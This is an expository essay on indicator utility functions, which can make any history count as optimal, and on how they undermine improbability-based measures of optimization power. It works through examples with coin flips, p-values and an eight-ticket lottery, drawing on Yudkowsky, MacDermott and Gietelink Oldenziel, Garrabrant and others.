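# Indicator Utility Functions That Make Any Trajectory Optimal

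## Measuring optimization, and a utility function fitted to whatever happened

An indicator utility function assigns the value one to a chosen history, or set of histories, and zero to all others. Such functions matter in decision theory and the theory of agency because they can make any system, whether a chess champion or a rock, count as a perfect optimizer. If the function assigns one only to the exact history the system produced, then the system brought about the only possible history with the highest value. This is a problem for attempts to measure optimization by the improbability of the result, especially the measure Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008).

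"Optimization" here means, roughly, that something pushes the world toward outcomes that rank high by some standard. It could be a person, a computer program or natural selection. The field has no accepted formal definition. The research group Dovetail reports on its wiki page *Defining optimization* that people mostly feel they recognize optimization on sight but struggle to say what they recognized.

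### Outcomes, orderings and baselines

One of Yudkowsky's illustrations shows the parts that a measure of optimization needs. A local friend drives a visitor to the airport in an unfamiliar city. The visitor cannot predict any of the turns but can confidently predict that the car will reach the airport. Suppose the trip has only three junctions, with a left or right turn at each, giving eight possible routes, and that all eight eventually reach the airport but each takes a different amount of time.

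A *history*, or trajectory, is a complete step-by-step record of what happened, such as the list of turns in one route. The eight routes are different histories, but all end in the same state, with the car at the airport. The *outcome space* is the set of alternatives with which we compare the actual outcome. For the visitor, it could be the eight routes or a much coarser set, such as "caught the flight" and "missed the flight".

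A *preference ordering* ranks the outcomes. For any two, it specifies which is better or that they tie, and it is consistent, so if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. The visitor, for example, ranks routes by speed. Despite the name, the mathematics doesn't require anyone to hold the preference. Dovetail's page on *Order-theoretic optimization* points out that a system can move toward higher-ranked states even if no one inside it judges any state better or worse.

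A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Unlike an ordering, it specifies how much better one outcome is than another. The visitor needs that information to choose between a route of middling speed and a gamble with even chances of the fastest route and the slowest, because knowing only that faster is better is not enough to decide.

The *baseline* is the probability distribution over outcomes that would hold if nothing were optimizing. For the car ride, it could come from a driver who turns at random at every junction, so that each route has probability 1/8.

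The unit is the *bit*. Each halving of a probability adds one bit, so an event of probability 1/2 carries one bit and an event of probability 1/8 carries three. *How to measure optimisation power* (Armstrong, 2012) quotes the example of a one-in-a-million solution, which is worth log₂(1,000,000), or about 19.9 bits.

### Yudkowsky's measure

Yudkowsky's idea was to ask how much of the outcome space is at least as good as what actually happened. The smaller that portion, the smaller the target that the process hit. In symbols, the optimization power of an outcome x is

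OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x)

where P is the baseline probability. If the friend takes the second-fastest of the eight routes, two routes are at least as good, namely that one and the fastest. Their combined probability is 2/8, or 1/4, and the score is 2 bits. The fastest route scores 3 bits. The slowest scores 0, since every route is at least as good as the slowest.

The simplest version counts outcomes, as above. In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023) replace the count with an explicit default distribution, so 2 bits always means that the default probability of doing at least this well is 1/4. The two versions can give different scores when the default distribution is uneven. Suppose aimless drivers tend to stay on the main road, and the two fastest routes both follow it and together have probability 1/2. The second-fastest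 route then scores only 1 bit. For an action with uncertain results, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel average the score over its possible outcomes.

Because of the logarithm, scores on independent tasks can be added together. On two unrelated trips, the chance that a random driver matches the second-fastest route both times is 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, which gives a score of 4 bits, or 2 for each trip.

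Yudkowsky wanted the number to measure both how small a target a process has hit relative to the size of the space and how surprised an observer should be by the result if no optimizer were present. He thought the second measure could be used directly in Bayesian updating, which revises beliefs in proportion to how well each hypothesis predicts the evidence. On this view, a highly optimized event is strong evidence for an optimizing process.

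A commenter on the essay pointed out that the score isn't enough for the second use. Evidence for an optimizer depends on how probable the result is both with and without one, and the formula includes only the probability without one. If every optimizer in some domain would achieve at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimizer, even though a result at least that good had only a 1 in 1,024 chance of arising without one.

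The baseline is harder to define than the three junctions suggest. A commenter on MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's follow-up, *Optimisation measures* (2023), quotes a passage that works through the airport case, with speed of arrival as the ordering and random turns as the baseline. The visitor does not expect random turns, because the visitor knows the friend is heading for the airport. To construct the baseline, the visitor has to disregard the friend's purpose but keep every other belief, and the passage gives no general method for doing this.

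### Fitting the function to the history

The formula depends only on the outcome, the ordering and the baseline, not on how the outcome came about. In the discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one commenter imagines two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world by the presser's own standards and one that delivers a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, but the scores are enormously different. Yudkowsky accepted this feature and treated effort and impressiveness as separate, more complicated matters. But it gives anyone free to choose the ordering a great deal of control over the score.

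The indicator utility function uses that control to the full. Let the outcome space H be a set of whole histories, and let h\* be the history that actually occurred. Define

u(h) = 1 if h = h\*, and u(h) = 0 otherwise.

Two facts follow at once:

- For every h other than h\*, u(h) = 0 < 1 = u(h\*), so h\* is the unique maximum of u.
- The set of histories at least as good as h\* is {h\*} alone, so OP(h\*) = −log₂ P(h\*).

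Suppose the friend takes the slowest of the eight routes. It scores 0 bits when the routes are ranked by speed, but 3 bits when they are ranked by the indicator function for that route, the same score the fastest route got under the speed ranking. The driver, the roads and the baseline are the same in both cases.

No other ordering could give that route more bits. Under any ordering, the set of histories at least as good as h\* contains h\*, so the set's probability is at least P(h\*). The fitted function always reaches this minimum. It also makes h\* "uniquely optimal", meaning strictly better than every alternative. A constant utility function, which gives every outcome the same value, would also make h\* a maximum, but it would make every other history a maximum too, so it scores 0 bits.

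The scores grow as the description of events becomes more detailed, because a more detailed history is less probable. Altair (2023), in *Draft: Detecting optimization*, notes that when outcomes vary continuously, any exact outcome has probability zero, so the formula returns infinity.

The function has appeared repeatedly, sometimes described only in words. Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, describes it for a robot that only twitches. The function assigns one to whatever the twitching in fact leads to and zero to anything else that might have followed. A closely related function rewards an agent for following a whole policy, a rule that gives its action after every possible past.

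### What the construction takes for granted

The two lines of proof are correct, so any objection must be to their assumptions. They assume that outcomes are whole histories, that the baseline allows alternatives, and that the utility function can be chosen afterwards. The seven cases in the following sections test these assumptions one by one.

If the utility function depends only on the car's final location, the best option is to assign 1 to "at the airport". All eight routes then tie, and the score drops from 3 bits to 0. Some results in the theory of rational choice depend on restrictions of this kind. *A simple toy coherence theorem* derives its result for an agent that values only the final state, with the rewards at all earlier steps set to zero. If the earlier rewards can be chosen freely, any policy is optimal for some choice of them, and the theorem no longer rules anything out.

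The baseline matters just as much. A road with no junctions has only one route, which has probability 1, and −log₂ 1 = 0. An indicator function fitted to that route still has its maximum there, but reaching it counts as zero bits of optimization. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) gives an example with the same structure, the cheese-craving stone. It takes a familiar thought experiment in which a mouse runs toward cheese in a maze and replaces the mouse with a stone. The stone cannot move, so nobody can distinguish its random behavior from its optimal behavior. A stone therefore scores zero if the baseline contains only its actual location, but it can score a great deal if the baseline includes other places it might have been.

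The formula does not include when the goal was chosen. If the driver turns at random, someone who names one of the eight routes before the trip will be right one time in eight, while someone who names the route afterward will be right every time. If both name the same route, they write down the same function u and compute the same 3 bits. A goal that someone picks after seeing the outcome is a *post-hoc target*.

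### Why the result matters

Formal definitions of optimization generally take the target as given. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), for example, defines an optimizer as a map that takes an amount of optimizing power, a target function over states of the world, and a starting distribution over those states, and returns a new distribution. Zero power leaves the distribution unchanged, and increasing the power never lowers the expected value of the target. This definition works well for someone who already knows the target, as the visitor in the car does. But an observer of an unfamiliar system has to infer the target from what the system does, and the indicator function is always among the candidates.

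If a baseline gives a rock on a hillside a million equally likely resting places, an indicator function fitted to the place where the rock actually lies gives it a score of 19.9 bits. An engineer would get the same score for a design that only one random attempt in a million could match. If every process gets a top score for some goal, a high score alone cannot distinguish an optimizer from any other process.

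People who work on these measures think a theory has to solve this problem. Altair calls it a paradox and wants it resolved before anyone accepts his own version of Yudkowsky's framework. Dovetail's researchers don't consider it a serious threat to the definitions they favor, but they require a good definition to resolve it. Measures built on other principles have the same problem. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how strongly an AI system pursues goals by how well the hypothesis that it is optimizing some utility function predicts its behavior. They write that any such measure needs a way to avoid the trivial result in which every policy maximizes a peculiar utility function that "overfits" to it. In statistics, a model overfits when it matches its data so closely that it captures their accidents along with any real pattern.

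Yudkowsky raised this difficulty when he proposed the measure. If you flip a coin thirty times and get a random-looking string of heads and tails, he asked, how do you know that no mind wanted exactly that string?

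## Thirty coin flips: every sequence gets the top score

Thirty coin flips can come out in 2³⁰, or 1,073,741,824, different ways. Suppose a run begins heads, tails, tails, heads and continues with no visible pattern. If the coin is fair, this sequence had probability 2⁻³⁰, the same as any other, including thirty heads in a row. No other sequence scores as high under this sequence's indicator function, so its optimization power is −log₂ 2⁻³⁰ = 30 bits.

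Thirty bits is also the highest possible score here, and the coin would have reached it with any sequence of flips. A mind that wanted exactly this string and fully controlled the coin would have produced the same flips and the same 30 bits. Yudkowsky raised this problem in *Measuring Optimization Power* and replied that supposing a mind is worthwhile only if it shortens the total description of events. But his formula doesn't include description length, so the score is the same with or without a mind controlling the coin.

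### What the fitted score measures

The coin example is simpler than the general case because all sequences of fair flips are equally likely. For any baseline P, the fitted score is −log₂ P(h\*), known in information theory as the surprisal of the history h\*. The score is higher when the history is less probable under P.

If a coin lands heads 90% of the time and its own behavior is the baseline, each head contributes −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits, and each tail contributes −log₂ 0.1, or about 3.32 bits. Thirty heads score about 4.6 bits and thirty tails about 99.7. A typical run, with 27 heads and three tails, scores about 14.1. So the coin scores higher when a few tails occur by chance than when every flip lands heads, the outcome it is biased toward.

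The average score over many runs is 30 × (0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322), or about 14.1 bits. This is the *entropy* of the thirty flips, the standard measure of how unpredictable they are. It is 30 bits for a fair coin and 0 for a coin with two heads. If we refit the target after every run, even a process that does nothing special gets an average score equal to its entropy.

The process need not follow the baseline. Suppose its histories actually follow another distribution, Q. For each history, −log₂ P(h) equals −log₂ Q(h) plus log₂(Q(h)/P(h)). Averaging both parts over Q gives

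average score = Σ Q(h) × (−log₂ P(h)) = H(Q) + D(Q‖P)

The sum on the left is the *cross-entropy* of Q and P. H(Q) is the entropy of the process. D(Q‖P), the *relative entropy*, measures how far the process differs from the baseline, and is zero when Q = P and positive otherwise.

The fitted score adds a system's own randomness (its entropy) to its departure from the baseline (its relative entropy), but someone looking for an optimizer should care about the departure. Against a fair-coin baseline, a machine that always prints thirty heads and a real fair coin both average 30 bits, though the machine's are all relative entropy and the coin's are all entropy. Against the baseline of the 90% coin, the machine scores 4.6 bits and the fair coin averages 52.1, of which 30 are its own randomness.

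A commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* proposed analogs of these quantities for an ordering that stays the same from run to run, including a relative version that subtracts the entropy of the process. Subtracting the entropy also helps here, at least on average. Against the fair-coin baseline, the fair coin's score drops to 0 bits and the machine's stays at 30. But the subtraction requires Q, which an observer who has seen only one run of thirty flips does not know. If the observer estimates Q from that run by assigning all the probability to the sequence that appeared, then H(Q) is zero and the coin's score returns to 30 bits. Another comment in the same discussion calls it "a bit circular" to define a utility function from a system's typical behavior and then score the system against it.

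### Why the constant utility function does no harm

The constant utility function also makes every outcome a maximum, but every sequence then scores 0 bits on Yudkowsky's measure. He counts all outcomes of "equal or greater rank", and when all 2³⁰ sequences tie, that set has probability 1. If he had counted only strictly better outcomes, the set would be empty, its probability would be zero, and every sequence would get an infinite score.

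An indicator function can also assign one to a larger set of sequences, and the score then falls somewhere between 0 and 30 bits:

| Sequences worth one | Probability for a fair coin | Score of the actual sequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All of them (the constant function) | 1 | 0 bits |
| Those that match the actual first flip | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| Those that match the actual first ten flips | 1/1,024 | 10 bits |
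| Only the actual sequence | 1/1,073,741,824 | 30 bits |

The actual sequence is optimal in every row, so optimality alone does not raise the score. The score depends on how much of the outcome space the function excludes. A critic who wants to show that any sequence can get the top score therefore needs the indicator function for that exact sequence.

### A target named before the flips

Suppose someone announces before the first flip that more heads are better. This ranks the sequences by their number of heads. Of the 2³⁰ sequences, 53,009,102, or about 4.9%, have 20 or more heads, so a sequence with 20 heads scores about 4.3 bits. A sequence with 15 heads scores 0.8 bits, and only all heads scores 30. The average score for a fair coin is about 1.2 bits.

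A low average is guaranteed for any ordering that someone fixes in advance. Under the baseline, the chance of scoring k bits or more is at most 2⁻ᵏ. For a finite outcome space the proof is short:

1. Let A be the set of outcomes that score at least k bits. If A is empty, the chance is zero and there is nothing to prove.
2. Otherwise, let w be the worst outcome in A (any of them, if several tie for worst), and let G be the set of all outcomes at least as good as w. Since w scores at least k bits, P(G) ≤ 2⁻ᵏ.
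3. Every outcome in A is at least as good as w, so A lies inside G. Therefore P(A) ≤ P(G) ≤ 2⁻ᵏ.

The limit on the average follows from this. Because scores are never negative, the average score equals the area under the curve that plots the chance of scoring at least t, for t from zero upward. That chance is never more than 2⁻ᵗ, so the average is at most the area under 2⁻ᵗ, which is 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 bits. An ordering without ties comes very close to this limit. If we rank the sequences alphabetically, for example, a fair coin averages just under 1.44 bits. Ties lower the average, which is why counting heads gives only 1.2 bits.

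### Where the proof fails

The proof needs one ordering that ranks all the members of A, since otherwise step 2 has no "worst outcome in A" to pick. If we refit the indicator function after the flips, each sequence gets its score from a different ordering. All 2³⁰ sequences score 30 bits, so A is the whole outcome space. We can still pick an arbitrary sequence w, but the set G of sequences at least as good as w, by w's own function, contains only w and so has probability 2⁻³⁰. Step 3 fails because the rest of A lies outside G, and the chance of scoring 30 bits is 1 instead of 2⁻³⁰.

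The same function is harmless if someone writes it down before the flips. A fair coin then scores 30 bits with probability 2⁻³⁰ and 0 bits otherwise, an average of about 0.00000003 bits. If the flips can be repeated, the function fitted to the first run can be used as a test, by flipping the coin thirty more times and scoring the second run against it. A fair coin will almost certainly score zero, but a mind that still wanted the original string and still controlled the coin would score 30 bits again.

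In an intermediate case, someone prepares N orderings before the flips and afterward reports whichever gives the highest score. Each ordering has a chance of at most 2⁻ᵏ of giving k bits or more, so the chance that at least one does is at most N × 2⁻ᵏ. To correct for preparing 1,024 orderings, we therefore subtract ten bits from the reported score, so a score of 14 should carry no more weight than a score of 4 on a single ordering. For all 2³⁰ indicator functions, we subtract 30 bits, which is the entire score.

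Probability theorists dealt with this problem long before anyone tried to measure optimization. Cournot's principle, usually credited to Antoine Cournot, holds that an event of very small probability will not happen. Taken literally, it is false, since thirty flips always produce a sequence of probability 2⁻³⁰. According to *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, Émile Borel, Paul Lévy and Andrei Kolmogorov all accepted a version that covers only an event singled out before a single trial. This version also justifies statistical tests, in which we reject a hypothesis if an event chosen in advance happens despite having a tiny probability under that hypothesis.

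Gurevich and Passmore (2011), in *Impugning Randomness, Convincingly*, argue that a target doesn't have to be chosen before the outcome. Suppose one person draws the king of spades, and a second person, apparently without any communication with the first, then names that card. The match is surprising even though the card was named after it was drawn. The choice of target only has to be independent of the outcome. The proof above has the same requirement, since it assumes a single ordering for all possible outcomes but makes no assumption about when that ordering was chosen.

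In a real case they discuss, Nicholas Caputo, a Democrat and county clerk in New Jersey, ran the drawings that decided which party got the top line on the ballot, and the Democrats got it 40 times out of 41. If each drawing was a fair toss between two parties, any particular record of 41 results had probability 2⁻⁴¹, so the low probability of the exact record is no reason for suspicion. But if we rank the records by the number of Democratic wins, only 42 of them are at least as good for the Democrats as Caputo's, and the score is 35.6 bits. Nobody had to announce that ordering beforehand, because anyone worried about a partisan clerk would have chosen it without seeing the results. In 1985 the New Jersey Supreme Court suggested changes to the procedure but did not order them, and Caputo was not punished.

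### The comparison with p-values

A commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* showed that a 10-bit result can be evidence against an optimizer, and also thought the measure suggests "the same fallacy as the one behind p-values". A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the tested hypothesis is true. This is the same as the probability in Yudkowsky's formula if the baseline is the tested hypothesis and "extreme" means high in the ordering.

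Some statisticians use the same logarithm for p-values. Greenland (2019), in *Valid P-Values Behave Exactly as They Should*, recommends converting a p-value p into −log₂ p, which he calls the S-value, and comparing it to a run of heads from a fair coin. The conventional threshold for statistical significance, p = 0.05, is 4.3 bits, so it is hardly more surprising than four heads in four tosses. The run with 20 heads out of thirty is almost exactly at that threshold.

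The resemblance is real, but it doesn't show that the measure is a mistake. The commenter wanted to take the baseline probability of the outcome itself, rather than of all outcomes at least as good, and divide it by the outcome's probability with an optimizer. The first change alone would ruin the measure, because −log₂ P(h\*) is the fitted score, which is 30 bits for every sequence.

The proposal works because of the division. Suppose the rival hypothesis is a mind that always gets the one sequence it wants, and each of the 2³⁰ sequences is equally likely to be that one. The actual sequence then has probability 2⁻³⁰ under this hypothesis, the same as under chance, so the ratio is 1 and the flips are no evidence either way. To get odds of a billion to one in favor of the mind, someone would have to choose its goal after seeing the flips and ignore how unlikely that goal was beforehand.

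To compute the ratio, however, we need to know how probable the outcome would be with an optimizer, which depends on what optimizers want and how well they achieve it. Yudkowsky's formula doesn't require this information. Omitting it is an advantage if we only want to say how small a target a process hit, but it also limits what we can conclude from the score. Rafi and Greenland (2020), in *Semantic and cognitive tools to aid statistical science*, stress that an S-value measures information against the tested hypothesis, not for it, so a low score would not show that the coin is fair. A high score doesn't support every rival hypothesis either. The 4.3 bits for 20 heads count against a fair coin, but they don't favor a mind that would always get at least 28 heads.

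The commenter was therefore right to doubt Yudkowsky's statement that the quantity "plugs directly into Bayesian updating". The commenter allowed that it might work if an optimizer were equally likely to achieve any number of bits. On that assumption, each additional bit doubles the odds in favor of an optimizer, but the odds start lower. If the optimizer's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 30 bits, and the ordering has almost no ties, an outcome favors an optimizer only above about 4.4 bits.

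*Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) gives an upper limit on the evidence a p-value can provide. For p below about 0.37, the data can raise the odds against the tested hypothesis by a factor of at most 1/(−e × p × ln p). The limit is about 2.5 for 20 heads, although a fair coin had only about a 1 in 20 chance of giving 20 or more. For a 10-bit result (p = 1/1,024), it is about 54, far below 1,024. Greenland and Rafi point out in *Technical Issues in the Interpretation of S-values* (2020) that this limit depends on strong restrictions on the rival hypotheses, and that a rival tailored to the data can exceed it. For example, a coin that lands heads exactly two thirds of the time makes a given sequence with 20 heads about 5.5 times as probable as a fair coin does.

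Adding scores together makes them even harder to interpret as evidence. Suppose we treat each of the thirty flips as a separate task in which heads is better than tails. Heads scores 1 bit and tails scores 0, so 20 heads total 20 bits instead of 4.3, and a fair coin averages 15 bits. Every preference ordering was fixed in advance, but the 2⁻ᵏ bound applies only to each flip, not to the total. Greenland and Rafi corrected a similar error in their own preprints, which had described S-values from independent sources as additive. Each test adds about 1.44 bits on average even when the tested hypothesis is true, so Greenland and Rafi compare the sum with what chance would produce over the same number of tests.

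The rules for using p-values, unlike these limits, explain what is wrong with the fitted score. A p-value is *valid* if, when the tested hypothesis is true, it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The S-value then averages 1.44 bits. With discrete data such as coin flips, p-values are usually only "conservatively valid", which means that small values turn up no more often than they would for a valid p-value. This is equivalent to the 2⁻ᵏ bound. An indicator function refitted after each run gives p = 2⁻³⁰ every time, so its p-value is not even conservatively valid. Greenland and Rafi require validity because without it the logarithm no longer measures surprise.

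Greenland gives an example that closely matches the refitted target. An experimenter reports p = 0.004, or 8 bits, which might be credible evidence. We then learn that the experimenter intended to get a p-value below 0.005 by any means, including moving or excluding subjects after randomization if necessary. The reported numbers are the same, but they now provide little or no evidence. Greenland argues that the experimenter's intentions matter because they affect which results could have appeared in the report, although some critics of p-values hold that identical data must be identical evidence whatever the experimenter intended. An observer who would have written a different indicator function for any other sequence is in the same position, because no sequence of flips could have scored below 30 bits.

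## A lottery with eight outcomes: measures that use amounts of utility

Yudkowsky's measure uses only the order of the outcomes, so a measure that also used amounts of utility might avoid giving 30 bits to a random run of coin flips. We can check this by hand with a small lottery. Eight tickets, numbered 1 to 8, are equally likely to be drawn. Ticket 5 is drawn, and an observer then writes down the indicator function for ticket 5. The ranking measure gives −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits.

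People who work on these measures had other reasons to want amounts of utility. Armstrong complained in *How to measure optimisation power* that the bit count shows how hard a solution is to find but not how good it is. A solution could be ten thousand bits harder to find and only slightly better. Altair (2012), in *Mathematical measures of optimization power*, compared two processes that reach equally good outcomes and have the same baseline probability of doing at least as well, but far better outcomes were available to the second. The second process seems less impressive, yet both get the same score.

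*Optimisation measures* gives an example where the ranking measure gives the worse of two actions a higher score. Three equally likely outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4. One action always produces a utility of 3, and the other has even chances of producing 0 or 4, for an average of 2. The first action scores 0.58 bits and the second scores 0.79.

### The share of expected utility

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel tried replacing baseline probability with baseline expected utility, so that the score of x depends on how much of that utility comes from outcomes at least as good as x. They counted utility from the worst outcome, w, so that adding a constant to every utility would make no difference:

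score(x) = −log₂ [ Σ P(y)(u(y) − u(w)) over outcomes y at least as good as x ÷ Σ P(y)(u(y) − u(w)) over all outcomes y ]

In the lottery, u(w) = 0. No other ticket is as good as ticket 5, so the first sum is 1/8 × 1 = 1/8. The second sum is also 1/8, because the other seven tickets add nothing. The share is 1, and the score is −log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

Every all-or-nothing goal gets this answer, though it seems right only for a fitted target. Suppose a locksmith tries to open a safe and succeeds, where a random attempt would have a one-in-a-million chance. If an open safe is worth 1 and a closed one 0, all the baseline expected utility comes from the open safe, so the locksmith scores 0 bits instead of 19.9. A locksmith who fails also scores 0, since every outcome is at least as good as failure.

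The score is 0 because the further the achieved outcome's utility is above the rest, the larger its share and the lower its score. An indicator function is the extreme case. The formula also fails in the case that motivated it. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wanted the second-best of three outcomes to score higher when it is nearly as good as the best than when it is barely better than the worst. But the worst outcome contributes nothing to either sum, so the second-best always has a share of 1 and scores 0.

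An observer who wants a high score can fit a different utility function. Suppose ticket 5 is worth 100, ticket 1 is worth 0, and the other six are worth 99 each. Ticket 5's share of the total utility is then 100/694, which gives 2.8 bits, almost as many as the ranking measure gives.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel rejected the measure for another reason, its sensitivity to the worst outcome. They argued that adding an imaginary outcome with probability zero and a hugely negative utility could make the score arbitrarily low. Such an outcome does affect the score, but by raising it. Suppose we add a ninth ticket that can never come up and is worth −100. Ticket 5 is then 101 above the worst, and the other seven real tickets are each 100 above it. The share falls from 1 to 101/801, and the score rises from 0 to 2.99 bits. As the imaginary ticket gets worse, the differences among the real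 tickets matter less, so the share approaches ticket 5's probability of 1/8 and the score approaches the ranking measure's 3 bits.

### Utility as code length

A different approach starts from data compression. An efficient code uses short strings for probable outcomes and long strings for improbable ones, and the ideal length for an outcome of probability R(x) is −log₂ R(x) bits. *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (johnswentworth, 2021) defines optimizing something as reducing the number of bits needed to describe it in a particular code. If the code comes from a model that assigns high probability to a house, a house takes fewer bits to describe than a pile of lumber, so building the house shortens the description.

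To get the code from a utility function, we turn utilities into probabilities:

R(x) = 2^u(x) ÷ Σ 2^u(y), with the sum over all outcomes y

The code length of x is then log₂ Σ 2^u(y) − u(x). The first term is the same for every outcome, so each unit of utility shortens the description by one bit. An action that maximizes expected utility also minimizes the average code length, which is the cross-entropy between R and the distribution of the action's results. Matt MacDermott pointed out in a comment on the post that the neuroscientist Karl Friston often constructs his distributions of preferred outcomes in the same way.

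For the indicator on ticket 5, the sum is 2 + 7 = 9. Ticket 5 has R = 2/9 and a code length of 2.17 bits, and every other ticket has R = 1/9 and a code length of 3.17 bits. The average code length is 3.04 bits for a fair draw and 2.17 bits if ticket 5 is certain to be drawn, which is 7/8 of a bit less.

If ticket 5 is worth M instead of 1, the saving becomes M × (1 − 1/8), which is 7 bits for M = 8 and 700 bits for M = 800. All these functions represent the same preferences, because multiplying a utility function by a positive number doesn't change which choices have the highest expected utility. The number of bits therefore depends on an arbitrary unit.

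The post acknowledges this freedom by deriving a family of models from each utility function, one for every positive scale. In a comment, however, johnswentworth argued that compression, unlike utility alone, provides a meaningful sense in which changes are large or small. That holds if someone specifies the model R directly. If R comes from a utility function, the size of the saving only restates the gain in expected utility, as MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel observed.

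The same problem affects the post's split of the average code length into the entropy of the action's results and their relative entropy to R. With M = 1, guaranteeing ticket 5 lowers the entropy from 3 bits to 0 but raises the relative entropy from 0.04 bits to 2.17, so the world becomes less like the model. With M = 20, the same action, under the same preferences, lowers the relative entropy from 14.5 bits to almost 0.

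The goal-directedness measure of MacDermott and colleagues removes the arbitrary unit by fitting the scale to the behavior. Their example is a mouse that always turns toward the cheese, with cheese worth 1 and no cheese worth −1. A model with a fixed scale gives the correct turn a probability of about 0.88, but doubling the utilities raises it to 0.98, so the mouse seems more goal-directed when the utilities are doubled. Their measure uses whichever scale best predicts the behavior, which gives the same model in both cases. The score is how much better this model predicts the behavior than uniform guessing does.

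If we treat the lottery as a choice among eight options, a chooser that always picks ticket 5 scores log₂ 8 = 3 bits for the indicator function, and a chooser that picks at random scores 0. Calculating these scores requires knowing the probability of each choice. MacDermott and colleagues also allow the score to be estimated from recorded histories, but if the only record is of the random chooser picking ticket 5 once, the best-fitting model assigns probability 1 to ticket 5 and the estimate is 3 bits.

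### What a measure should satisfy

In *Optimisation measures*, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel approached the problem from the other end and listed what they wanted from a measure. Its inputs are the baseline P, the distribution Q that results from an action, and the utility function u. They had seven requirements:

1. The score changes continuously with P, Q and u.
2. Multiplying u by a positive number leaves the score unchanged.
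3. Adding a constant to u leaves the score unchanged.
4. The score is zero whenever P and Q give the same expected utility.
5. Higher expected utility always means a higher score.
6. If an action's results are a mixture of two distributions, its score is the same mixture of their scores.
7. The measure is "interesting and not weird".

The sixth holds exactly when the score of an action is the average of the scores for single outcomes. The ranking measure and the share measure both satisfy it, but both violate the first, fourth and fifth. A commenter doubted the fourth and fifth because getting away with a robbery may be harder than getting a menial job and still bring in less money. Someone replied that we may want to credit only useful optimization.

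The post's impossibility result concerns the informal seventh requirement. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel proved that a measure satisfies the first six if and only if it equals the expected value under Q of a version of u that has been shifted so that its baseline average is zero and rescaled by some continuous rule. They considered this uninteresting because it restates expected utility. They acknowledged that a subtle choice of scale might still produce an interesting measure, so they called the result moderately strong evidence against finding one that meets all seven requirements.

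Read literally, the list fails even without the seventh requirement, because of the constant utility function:

- Take an action that raises expected utility under some u. By requirements 4 and 5, its score is a positive number c.
- Halve u again and again. By requirement 2, the score stays at c.
- The halved functions approach the function that is zero everywhere. By requirement 1 the score for that function must be c, but by requirement 4 it must be 0.

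If we exclude constant functions, the contradiction disappears and the theorem describes the remaining measures. They differ only in how they choose the scale, which determines the score of an indicator function.

The post's example picks two fixed outcomes and divides the gain in expected utility by the difference between their utilities. Suppose these are tickets 1 and 2, in that order. Guaranteeing ticket 1 then scores 7/8 under its indicator function. Guaranteeing ticket 2 scores −7/8 under its own, which violates requirement 5 because expected utility went up. For ticket 5, the difference is zero, and the authors' convention makes the score infinite. Dividing by the gap between the highest and lowest utilities avoids both problems and gives 7/8 for every ticket.

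A commenter on *Mathematical measures of optimization power* suggested dividing by the standard deviation of expected utility across the agent's options. If each of eight options secures a different ticket, the standard deviation for an indicator function is √7/8, and the score is (7/8) ÷ (√7/8) = √7, or about 2.65. With N equally likely outcomes, the score is √(N − 1). An indicator function fitted to the outcome therefore scores about 1,000 in a lottery with a million tickets and about 32,768 for thirty coin flips. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the arbitrary unit, but the score again rises with the improbability of whatever happened.

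Altair's own proposal divides the rate of change of expected utility by the absolute value of expected utility. The version in *Optimisation measures* divides the total gain by the absolute value of the baseline average, which gives (7/8) ÷ (1/8) = 7 for the indicator function. Adding 1 to every utility changes the same action's score to 7/9. The measure therefore needs a natural zero for utility, which Altair tentatively placed at the point where a process has no resources to do anything.

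### Garrabrant's least disturbance

Scott Garrabrant's proposal, which MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel present in the same post, gives up the sixth requirement. It starts with a measure of "disturbance", meaning how far an action changes the probabilities, regardless of any goal. The optimization in an action is the least disturbance that would achieve a result at least as good:

score = the minimum of D(P‖P′) over all distributions P′ with at least as much expected utility as Q

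If a smaller change would have done just as well, the excess earns no credit. When an action lowers expected utility, the full version gives a negative score based on the smallest disturbance needed to return to the baseline level.

For the indicator function on ticket 5, a distribution is at least as good as certain success only if it puts all its probability on ticket 5. The relative entropy D(P‖P′) is infinite whenever P′ gives zero probability to an outcome that is possible under P. Here P′ gives zero probability to the other seven tickets, so the score is infinite. Raising the chance of ticket 5 to 50% scores 0.46 bits, and raising it to 99% scores 5.3 bits.

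The infinity comes from the order of the two distributions. The post notes that other measures of disturbance are possible, and with D(P′‖P), guaranteed success scores log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Suppose someone forces ticket 5 to come up but would have been just as happy with ticket 6. Under this measure, the total disturbance is 3 bits, but limiting the draw to those two tickets would have taken only 2, so the score is 2. An observer who fits the indicator function to ticket 5 alone raises the score to 3, because under that function all of the disturbance was needed.

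### Chance, control and purpose

Garrabrant's measure has no scores for single outcomes, so we can't apply it to "ticket 5 came up" without specifying Q. The other measures can give very different results depending on whether Q makes ticket 5 certain or leaves the draw to chance. The table uses the indicator function for ticket 5 in both cases.

| Measure | Ticket 5 is certain | The draw is fair (Q = P) |
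| --- | --- | --- |
| Ranking, averaged over Q | 3 bits | 0.375 bits |
| Share of expected utility, averaged over Q | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Code length saved, with ticket 5 worth M | 7M/8 bits | 0 bits |
| Gain in expected utility ÷ range of utilities | 7/8 | 0 |
| Gain ÷ standard deviation | 2.65 | 0 |
| Gain ÷ absolute baseline average | 7 | 0 |
| Least disturbance, D(P‖P′) | infinite | 0 bits |
| Least disturbance, D(P′‖P) | 3 bits | 0 bits |
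| Goal-directedness | 3 bits | 0 bits |

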